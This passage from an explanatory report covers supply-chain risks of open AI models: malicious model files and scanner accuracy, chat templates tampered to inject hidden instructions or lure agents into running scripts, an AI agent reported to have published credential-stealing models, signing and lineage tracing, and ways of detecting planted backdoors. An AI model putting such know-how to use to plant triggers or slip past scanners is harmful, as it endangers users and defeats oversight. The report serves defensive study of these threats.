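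They also tested three widely used scanners on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Ali and Case tried the same scanners on 41 malicious models they had found among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026.

| Scanner | PickleBench files it could scan | False alarms on harmless files | Malicious PickleBench files missed | Malicious 2026 uploads missed |
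|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 71% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 44% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 20% |

PickleScan missed no malicious files in one study and 44 percent in the other. The results differ partly because Qin and colleagues counted misses only among files a scanner could read, whereas Ali and Case also counted files in formats the scanner could not handle. The studies also used different malicious files. A scanner that does well on known attacks may still lack an entry for a function in a new upload, and attackers can test a file against the free scanners before publishing it. The results from recent uploads are more relevant to an adopter choosing a recent model, but they are somewhat unfair to the older tools because Ali and Case found the 41 models with their own scanner.

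False alarms are a problem even when a scanner catches most attacks. Ali and Case combined the results of all the conventional scanners they tested and got 565 warnings on a subset of 10,000 models, of which eight were correct. A reviewer at Brackwell who dismissed every warning would have been right about 99 percent of the time, and could get into the habit of ignoring warnings as a result.

Newer tools reduce this burden by analyzing what the code does. Qin and colleagues' DITTO traces a pickle file's instructions without running the risky ones, then gives the relevant ones to a language model to judge. On PickleBench, it had a false alarm rate of 0.7 percent and missed none of the 92 malicious files, but a version that used GPT-4.1-nano as its language model missed 24.

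Ali and Case's ModelShield loads and runs a model in a controlled environment and records what it does to the computer. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 37 of 84 malicious ones. Most of the missed files contained code that did nothing harmful when it ran, or that could not run in the test environment. Code that waits for a particular input or a later date could also escape notice. Ali and Case therefore recommend using such a tool alongside a conventional scanner.

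### Code and templates beside the weights

Safetensors offers no protection against a repository's custom loading code or its chat template.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes a case that JFrog's researchers found on November 24. An AI agent had published a supposed Llama model whose loading code stole passwords and other credentials. The agent exposed its own keys when it tested the model on its own machine. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another malicious model under a new name, this time with no weights, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

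For many standard architectures, Brackwell can avoid reviewing custom code by leaving it disabled and rejecting any model that won't load without it.

The chat template is also a small program. Düzgün explains that it can add text the user never sees, and that models in safetensors format carry templates too, in a separate file. In a refund assistant, a tampered template could add an instruction to approve certain requests. The weights and their hash would still match those of the original model.

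Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. Two contained a Windows program that gives an outsider control of the computer, along with templates meant to get the user to start it. The other three had templates meant to make AI agents download and run a script. The attacker in the two Windows cases changed the templates after the original upload, so an early review would have missed part of the attack.

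Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). But an identical copy of one was still available from Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a repository also doesn't remove the copies users already have.

A template is easier to inspect than weights because it is text and usually short. Brackwell can compare it with the original publisher's version or write its own. Brackwell should check the template again whenever it accepts a new revision.

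### Imitations of well-known models

Many malicious uploads attract users by using a familiar name. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" that imitated an OpenAI model and carried malware, according to Sina's *HuggingFace现山寨OpenAI模型项目，内含恶意木马* (2026). In October another security company, Pluto Security, reported mass impersonation on the hub, including fake Qwen2 models that used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reported that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

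An adopter can catch some fake models by checking file sizes. Ali and Case describe an upload from March 2026 that claimed to be a Qwen2 model. Its weights should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was 10 kilobytes. It gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it, and it was downloaded 108 times over three days before ModelShield flagged it. The hub's scanners had not detected it.

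Some attackers spread malware without a malicious model file. In December, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on pages that steered visitors toward password-stealing software. If the malware is on another site, a scan of the repository can come back clean. The campaign targeted gamers, but an attacker could just as easily use a fake model card to tell an engineer to install a "required" program.

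Hugging Face has responded to reported cases mainly by disabling the repositories, but it has also expanded its scanning. After Digregorio and colleagues disclosed their first Keras flaw, for example, the company announced new Protect AI checks that covered it. Such changes help with known attacks, but an adopter may download a model before anyone has reported it.

The total number of malicious models is uncertain because counts often mix attacks with lesser concerns. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or about one affected model for every 27 repositories. In 2026, Ali and Case found 41 confirmed cases, or about one in 2,600 uploads. The samples and methods differ, and ModelShield misses some attacks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of Protect AI's findings were not attacks.

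### What a clean result is worth

Suppose Brackwell chooses a model from a verified publisher. The weights are in safetensors and have a plausible size, the model needs no custom code, the template contains nothing odd, and every scan is clean. The files are then unlikely to harm Brackwell's computers, but the scans are only part of the reason. Malicious uploads are already rare, and a scanner that misses 44 percent of them removes only a little more than half of the remaining risk. Avoiding pickle and custom code reduces the risk more, because it removes two of the main ways a model can run a program.

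Hub signals and file scans are not evidence of what a model has learned. A model that approves any refund for a customer who sounds angry can have the same file format and clean badges as one that follows Brackwell's refund policy.

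## Tracing where a model came from

After a clean scan, Brackwell can be fairly confident that a model's files are safe to load. But the files could still be an altered copy, and the publisher may have built the model from someone else's without saying so. Hashes, pinned versions and signatures guard against altered copies. To find out whether a model was built from another, Brackwell has to compare weights or rely on documents.

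### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

Brackwell can use a hash to confirm that the file it deploys is the one it approved. An engineer computes the hash at approval and records it in the inventory, and the deployment software computes it again before loading the model. If a disk error or an intruder has changed the file in between, the two hashes differ. The tokenizer, the chat template and each weight file need their own hashes, because someone could change any of them separately.

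Pinning a version prevents a publisher's update from changing the model that a company downloads without the company noticing. Download code that names only a repository normally fetches the newest version. Hugging Face gives every saved change a long identifier, and code that includes the identifier requests exactly that version. If the publisher uploads a revised model next month, Brackwell keeps the one it tested until somebody decides to switch. The publisher might also delete the repository, so Brackwell should keep its own copy.

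Neither precaution helps if the first download was wrong. A stored hash shows that a file's bytes have not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not "whether they were ever the right bytes" (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing is for the bad days*). If an intruder replaced the model on Monday and Brackwell approved it on Tuesday, every later check would confirm the intruder's version.

A digital signature can catch this unless the intruder also controls the publisher's key. However, some software registries sign whatever reaches them, according to *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026). A release uploaded with a stolen access token then gets the same signature as a genuine one. Such a signature protects users from copies altered elsewhere, but not from a hijacked account, so a signature that the publisher makes before uploading is more useful to Brackwell.

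### How model signing works

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, introduced a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a process that works for any file format:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
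2. It signs the manifest with a secret key, so that one signature covers the weights, settings and tokenizer together.
3. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The adopter's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.

A publisher that signs models with a long-term key has to protect that key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids this. The publisher's training software proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, which lets users verify the model long after the certificate has expired, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. By monitoring the log, the publisher can also detect models that an insider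 has signed in its name without permission. To verify a model signed with an ordinary key, the adopter uses the publisher's known public key instead, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025).

The adopter must know whose signature to expect. To verify one of IBM's Granite models, a user gives the verification program a particular IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service. If Brackwell accepted any valid signature, an impostor could sign a fake Granite model under their own email address and pass. Brackwell should get the expected identity from IBM's website rather than the model's page, where an intruder could change the instructions. The check can fail for harmless reasons, such as an incomplete download or files the user has added or changed, so IBM tells users to rule these out first.

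Signing systems can have flaws of their own. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes one the company found in Sigstore. An attacker could use it to turn a single stolen login token into permanent signing access, which would defeat the purpose of a short-lived certificate.

### Who signs models

Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere announced in *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) that it had signed all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face, according to its *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, although its instructions still describe the feature as experimental.

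These companies seem to be exceptions. *modelvet*, a small tool that checks Hugging Face models for signatures, describes signing on the hub as "essentially unadopted". That is its developer's impression, not a count, but Brackwell will probably find that many good candidates have no signature. A missing signature means little if the publisher has never signed anything, but it would be a reason to stop if the model were presented as part of Cohere's Command family.

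Hubs could make signing much more common. OpenSSF describes a setup where the hub verifies each signature, displays a "signed" status and controls who may sign for an organization. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting it. Most users would then benefit without doing anything, but they would rely on the hub to check signatures correctly. Brackwell could verify the signatures itself for the few models it deploys.

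### How weights show a shared ancestor

Brackwell can't tell from a valid signature whether an honest company started from another publisher's model, but it can often tell by comparing the two models' weights. Training from scratch starts with random numbers, so two separate runs end with very different weights, even for models of the same shape. Finetuning usually changes existing weights only a little.

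One way to measure the resemblance is cosine similarity. It treats two lists of numbers as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the arrows' lengths. Suppose three weights in a base model are 0.80, −0.30 and 0.50, and after finetuning they are 0.79, −0.28 and 0.52. The two lists have a similarity of about 0.9995, where 1 means exactly the same direction. An unrelated model might have −0.20, 0.60 and 0.70 in the same positions, which gives a similarity to the base model of about 0.01. Chance could easily produce a close match between three numbers, but not between millions.

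A shared architecture or tokenizer is weaker evidence that one model came from another. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build models from many of the same components, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. Separately trained models can also share a tokenizer. StableLM and Pythia both use the one from an earlier model, GPT-NeoX, but neither started from the other's weights.

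The toolkit is the Model Provenance Kit, which the networking company Cisco released in 2026. It first compares two models' settings files, which takes milliseconds, and counts the models as related if their architectures are identical. This shortcut can give false matches, because a company can train a model from scratch using someone else's published architecture. If Brackwell gets a match at this stage, it should compare the weights too.

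When the settings are inconclusive, the kit calculates five measures from the weights. Two of them use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the embeddings of different tokens are positioned relative to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The sizes of the embeddings, which reflect how common words were in training |
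| Norm layer fingerprint | Small layers that finetuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The kit combines these into a score from 0 to 1. If it can't calculate one of them, for instance because the models have different numbers of layers, it uses the rest. It reports similarities between tokenizers but leaves them out of the score.

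Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, with 0.70 as the threshold for a match. The kit classified 107 of the 111 pairs correctly, and the published error rates imply three missed relationships and one false match. It detected every ordinary derivative, including finetuned models and quantized ones, which store their weights less precisely to save space. It also correctly classified OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama, as unrelated to Llama 2.

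These are good results for the case Brackwell cares about most, a finetuned model under a new name. But Cisco designed both the kit and the test, and 111 pairs is a small sample. The kit can also search a database of about 150 base models for a candidate's possible ancestors, and a low error rate matters more in a search. At a rate of one false match per 56 unrelated pairs, searching the whole database would produce two or three false matches. The true rate is probably lower, since Cisco deliberately included confusing pairs in the test, but Brackwell should still examine any match more closely. The search may also miss the ancestor because it isn't in the database.

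A match doesn't show which model came first. Brackwell's candidate might descend from Qwen, or both might descend from a third model. Release dates and the publisher's own account can usually settle this.

### When retraining hides the connection

The kit's four errors all involved extreme changes to a model. In one kind of error, a developer had cut a 12-layer model to four layers and halved their width. In another, the developer had rebuilt the vocabulary and continued training on specialist text. Cisco considers such cases a fundamental limit of comparing two models' weights.

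Distillation can leave even less to compare, because a model trained from scratch on another model's answers may imitate its style and abilities without inheriting any of its weights. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, of using Claude, GPT and other American models in this way. Moonshot has denied an earlier accusation. If the agencies are right, Moonshot's and Alibaba's models learned partly from American models, but comparing weights probably wouldn't show it.

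People can also hide a model's ancestry. The UK AI Security Institute says that someone can get around current tracing methods "with some effort", but considers them useful, as fingerprints are to the police. It thinks the main obstacle is getting model hubs to build them in. For Brackwell, a strong match is good evidence of a shared ancestor, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that the publisher trained the model from scratch.

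### The model behind Composer 2

Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model that Help Net Security identifies as Kimi 2.5. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees wrote that the connection "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model". Their account drew on Anysphere's technical report and press coverage. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) notes that in April 2026 Anysphere received one of the letters that opened the committees' investigation.

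Building on an open-weight model is normal, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the report's first 20 pages that Anysphere had broken the law. The problem was that customers didn't know Cursor used Kimi, a Chinese model. A company with a rule against Chinese models could have broken it without knowing. If researchers had announced a flaw in Kimi, a customer's security team would have had no reason to check Cursor.

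Few of the methods in this section would have helped those customers. Composer 2 is proprietary, so they could use it but not download its weights, which they would have needed to compute a hash or run Cisco's kit. A valid signature would have shown only that the model came from Anysphere, which they already knew.

Asking the model who made it would have produced poor evidence, because models repeat names from their training text and a company can instruct its model to use any name. If the service reported how many tokens each message used, a technical customer could have sent it unusual strings and compared the counts with Kimi's. Matching counts would have pointed to a shared tokenizer and justified further questions, but as StableLM and Pythia show, they would not have proved that the model came from Kimi.

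The most practical check was to ask Anysphere in writing before buying. A customer could have requested the name and version of the base model, its licence, a description of later training and notice of any change. A refusal would have been informative, and a false answer in a contract would have had legal consequences. A large customer might also have asked for an independent auditor to compare Composer 2's weights with Kimi's.

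The Moonshot connection's effect on Composer 2's behaviour is less clear. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner wrote that renamed models carry "the original model's training and behavior" into other products. That is reasonable for training but goes too far for behaviour, which later training can change considerably. A customer who knew that Composer 2 came from Kimi would have known what to test for, but would still have needed to run the tests to learn how the model behaved.

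Brackwell is in a better position than Cursor's customers because it will have its candidate model's weights. Like Anysphere, it will sell a service built on another company's model. If it records the base model from the start, it can tell business customers which one it used when they ask.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials would record a model's origins in a form that software can read. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as ways to list the components of ordinary software. SPDX 3.0 added sections for AI models and datasets, with fields for training, known limitations and safety risks. CycloneDX can describe a model's architecture, datasets, test results and intended uses, and can list the earlier models it was derived from.

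Completing the form requires information from several parties. Brackwell's might look like this:

| Information | Who can supply it | How Brackwell can check it |
|---|---|---|
| File hashes | Brackwell's software | Compute them again |
| Publisher and version | The publisher and the hub | Verify the signature and pin the version |
| Earlier models | The publisher | Compare the weights |
| Licence | The publisher | Have a lawyer read it, along with any earlier licences |
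| Original training data | The publisher | Usually it can't |
| Finetuning data | Brackwell | Consult its own records |
| Test results | The publisher and Brackwell | Run the tests again |

Software can produce the first row automatically, but the publisher may refuse to disclose its training data or no longer have a good record of it. Ajibode and colleagues report that these bills are not widely used. They cite earlier research that found them hard to produce or audit because the necessary data is missing.

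The list of earlier models can be incomplete too. Fewer than a third of either group in their survey traced a model's lineage past its immediate parent. Checking the parent is often enough, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face were of models at least two rounds of modification away from the original. Those models could have a restrictive licence or a forbidden publisher further back than most people look.

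A company can use even an incomplete bill to enforce some rules automatically. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrates a system that reads a model's CycloneDX bill before allowing the model to run. The system refused a model with a valid signature because its bill listed a licence that the rules did not allow. Brackwell could similarly block any model whose bill lists a banned ancestor, but the model would pass if its publisher had left that ancestor out.

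Sharif points out in a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that SPDX and CycloneDX record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. The draft proposes an unbroken chain of signed records from the training data to each of the model's answers. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also sets out a path toward tamper-proof records, and OpenSSF is working with the coalition to add details such as training data sources and hardware to its signing format. Signed records would stop other people from altering a publisher's statements, but the publisher could still sign a false one.

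Governments have begun to ask for more documentation. The European Union's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems, including information about training data and methods, according to Help Net Security. In the United States, the House committees' November 2026 report included a model provenance standard and an AI bill of materials among its 12 policy recommendations. A standard would help most if it required publishers to name every earlier model theirs was built from, since adopters can often test that claim against the weights. A requirement to describe the training data would be harder to enforce.

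### Trust in the publisher

In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, an open-source project that makes image-recognition software. The project's releases came with attestations, which are signed statements of where a file came from. Nesbitt recounts that the first malicious releases came through the project's own release process and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded later releases with a leaked access token, and these had no attestations. The difference helped investigators work out what happened, but a user who trusted every release with a valid attestation would have installed the first batch.

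Some software distributors rely less on other people's finished files by building programs themselves. Debian, a Linux distributor, does this on its own machines from source code that vetted contributors upload. To do the same, a model hub would have to retrain each model, which would take enormous computing power and training data that publishers usually keep private. Proving how a publisher trained a model, without retraining it, is a separate and harder problem.

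Brackwell could therefore have a complete and accurate history of a model and still not know whether the model is sound. If it has good reason to trust the publisher, it can use the history to justify trusting the copy on its own servers. If it has never heard of the publisher, it at least knows from the history whom to investigate.

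## Scanning the weights for planted behaviour

When an adopter can't tell from a model's history whether it contains a backdoor, it can scan the model's weights for signs of one. The person running the scan usually doesn't know the trigger or what it makes the model do.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, allows more than 30 billion trillion different five-token phrases. A tester who found the right one by chance might not notice its effect, since Brackwell's assistant could just approve a refund it should have refused. Researchers therefore look for side effects that planting a backdoor tends to leave in a model.

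### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, announced in February 2026, makes fewer assumptions than most, and other researchers have since tested it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scanner works using only a model's files. Microsoft lists three signs of a backdoor in its summary of the research.

Backdoored models tend to repeat the text used to plant the backdoor. If an engineer gives a model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, the model often writes the message itself, and the result can closely resemble a training example. Bullwinkel and colleagues collected 6,120 such outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that most often had close matches among these outputs all contained the trigger.

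A trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. The model's attention mechanism determines how much it draws on each earlier token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. The reply also became more predictable, because the trigger pushed the model toward the planted behaviour.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports unusual attention in backdoored models, but there the models paid extra attention to the trigger. This supports the general claim that triggers disturb attention more than the claim that they always do so in the way Microsoft describes. The disturbance appeared only when the trigger was in the input, so a scanner needs candidate triggers before it can use this sign.

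Finally, backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that part of a trigger often works. In backdoored versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful replies. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase.

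The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner generates 510 outputs from the markers alone, varying how randomly the model chooses each token.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and finds strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts those strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one before a few general prompts, and keeps the ten with the most suspicious scores.
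4. It puts each of the ten before a set of test prompts and measures how much the replies change.

For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the score in the third step is:

score = 0.2 × *A* + 0.6 × *H* + 0.2 × *D*

*A* is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. *H* is mainly the average entropy of the reply, which measures how unpredictable each token is. Entropy is 0 when the next token is certain and 2 bits when four tokens are equally likely. *H* also includes penalties for phrases that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. *D* falls as the model's usual reply becomes less probable. A real trigger should lower all three, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

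The fourth step uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The scanner measures how alike the model's answers are with and without the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes that figure by more than 0.5. The engineer also gets the candidate and can type it in to see how the model responds, which makes a warning much easier to investigate than a score alone.

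Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. For these models, they changed the weights in the formula and counted security flaws in the code instead of comparing answers. Someone using the scanner therefore doesn't need to know the planted behaviour, but does have to choose what kind of change to measure. Neither measure is well suited to a backdoor that makes a model approve refunds in varied wording. Brackwell would need to add its own measure, such as the share of improper refund requests that the model approves.

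### How well it works

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed reply (88 percent) and five of the six whose backdoor produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5 percent of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean version of Llama 2 came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

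In two of the five missed fixed-reply models, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, the scanner picked out pieces of the planted reply instead of the trigger, which had no effect when it put them before a question. The planted reply was a hostile sentence, so an engineer who read the candidates might have suspected a problem even though the scanner passed the model. Brackwell's engineers should read the list of candidates as well as the scanner's verdict.

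Independent results are less encouraging. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran the released scanner on four models with trigger phrases, and it caught two. The two models it missed came from a different study, and their triggers worked every time but never appeared in the 510 outputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) also found only weak signs of memorization in their own backdoored model. The 88 percent detection rate therefore seems to depend on how strongly a model has memorized the planted text, which an adopter can't know in advance.

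Sun and colleagues also scanned 18 models that inserted biased content whenever they performed a particular kind of task. The scanner flagged none of them and none of eight clean models. Fragments of the biased content appeared in the outputs of all 18, but the models had no trigger phrase for the scanner to find. Brackwell would face the same problem with a model that favoured one manufacturer whenever a customer asked it to compare two toasters.

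The scan takes little compute compared with training because the scanner runs the model without changing it. Across 30 models, Sun and colleagues generated 15,300 outputs and scored 6,642 candidates, or about 510 outputs and 220 candidates per model.

Microsoft acknowledges several limits. The scanner needs the weights, so customers of a closed service such as Composer 2 cannot use it. It works best on backdoors with a fixed reply and may miss some other kinds, including triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. The researchers have not tried it on models that also handle images. It is also uncertain whether the scanner works on models as large as gpt-oss-120b, which is more than eight times the size of the largest model they tested.

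### Other ways to reconstruct a backdoor

Trigger inversion works backward from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it. This is harder for language models than for image models, because software can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel, and check whether each change gets closer to causing the behaviour. Some words also have a natural effect that resembles a trigger's. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model toward judging a text positive even without a backdoor.

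BAIT, a scanner from 2025, reconstructs the planted reply. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT assumes that a backdoored model will complete the planted reply once it has the first token, even without the trigger. It therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of that reply. If one leads to the same continuation across many unrelated prompts, BAIT flags the model.

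According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers tested it on 153 models and reported an average AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. An AUC of 0.98 means that BAIT would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98 percent of the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own models. They also tried ICLScan, which puts a harmless dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up unusually easily.

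| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft compared its own scanner with competitors on backdoors it had made, so these figures may be biased in its scanner's favour. ICLScan also had to be given the planted behaviour to detect any of the models, and an adopter usually wouldn't know that behaviour.

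An adopter may at least know which behaviour it fears. To test how much this knowledge helps, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters in *ToxScreen*. Methods that searched for the planted trigger by gradual optimization never found it. Instead, they found strings that make many models misbehave, whether or not those models have a backdoor.

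A simpler method worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the feared behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, and a list of single tokens would not contain a trigger that was a longer phrase. Some of the 14 first-place rankings were also meaningless. For example, 97 percent of random tokens caused the behaviour in one model.

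Brackwell could try the same thing with refund requests that its assistant should refuse. Testing 24,000 tokens on 150 requests would mean generating and checking 3.6 million replies. That is feasible for a small model, but the search would miss any trigger longer than one token.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as a particular year, assuming the tester already knew the planted behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a model to describe its own trigger, which takes much more work than a scan.

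The longest public effort on this problem was TrojAI, a program that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call trigger inversion arguably its most successful approach, particularly as models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was faster but worked best on small models and when the tester had reference models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fits this pattern. Its statistic identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but only in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models.

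### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple test of a model's internal state, which at each layer is a long list of numbers. Researchers compare the lists for contrasting inputs and find a direction that separates them. They then score a new input by how far its list points that way:

probe score = *h* · *u*

Here *h* is the internal state and *u* is the direction. The dot has the same meaning as in the formula for cosine similarity.

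In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes to detect when backdoored "sleeper agent" models were about to behave badly. The probes separated the inputs that would trigger bad behaviour from the rest with an AUC above 0.99, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The researchers built them without using the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the trigger changed the models' internal state so much that probes along many different directions could detect it. A backdoor with a smaller internal effect might be harder to detect.

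A probe can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains it, so it is more useful for monitoring a running assistant than for approving a model. If none of Brackwell's test messages contains the trigger, the probe will miss the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered prompts from ordinary ones in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but its researchers already knew the triggers.

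A probe can also test for the wrong property. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a model in which a Latin phrase harmlessly switches the output from English to French. Probes for language still classified the model's internal state as English through its middle and later layers. A monitor that relied on those probes at those layers would have missed the coming switch.

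### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An adopter can look for a backdoor planted during finetuning by comparing the finetuned model with the one it came from. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts one model's internal activity from the other's on the first few tokens of random text. The difference often reveals what the finetuning was about. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities the two models give to each possible next token, and it identified hidden training objectives in some cases where earlier methods had failed.

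Sun and colleagues used a similar comparison to look for biased content that had no trigger phrase. Their method finds the three tasks, out of 141, on which the two models' token probabilities differ most. It then looks for new wording that recurs in the finetuned model's replies to those tasks.

The method identified the correct task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models. Many of the backdoors it missed were weak, and only 53 of the Llama models produced the planted content in at least 60 percent of the relevant replies. The method wrongly flagged one of 17 clean models in that comparison. A bigger weakness is that it searches a fixed list of tasks. With the affected task removed from the list, it passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.

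If Brackwell is considering a small company's finetuned version of Qwen, it can download the original and make this comparison, so the record of the model's lineage is directly useful for finding a backdoor. But if Brackwell starts from Qwen itself, it may have no earlier version to compare. Even if Alibaba has published one, both versions could contain a backdoor from the first round of training.

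Haselhorst and colleagues offer a partial solution. They take a public model that they assume is clean, possibly from another family, and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its response to a rare trigger. They then look for prompts on which the two models still differ.

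The researchers tested the method by ranking 518 groups of prompts, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for random order. For a sleeper agent with a fixed trigger phrase, it scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random order. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, and they thought any large collection would contain such groups. An adopter with a narrower collection might get worse results.

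| Method | Comparison model needed | Other main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | None | A way to measure the planted change |
| BAIT | None | A fixed planted reply |
| Token look-up | None | A known behaviour to test for |
| Probe | None | An input that contains the trigger |
| Comparison with predecessor | The model before finetuning | Text or tasks that reveal the difference |
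| Activation matching | A public model assumed to be clean | Prompts close to the trigger's subject |

### What a flagged result means

Even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 is compromised, and that a scanner detects 90 percent of compromised models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. These numbers are invented. If a hub scans 100,000 models, the results are:

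| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, or about 8 percent, are compromised. A flag therefore justifies investigating the model further but is poor grounds for accusing its publisher.

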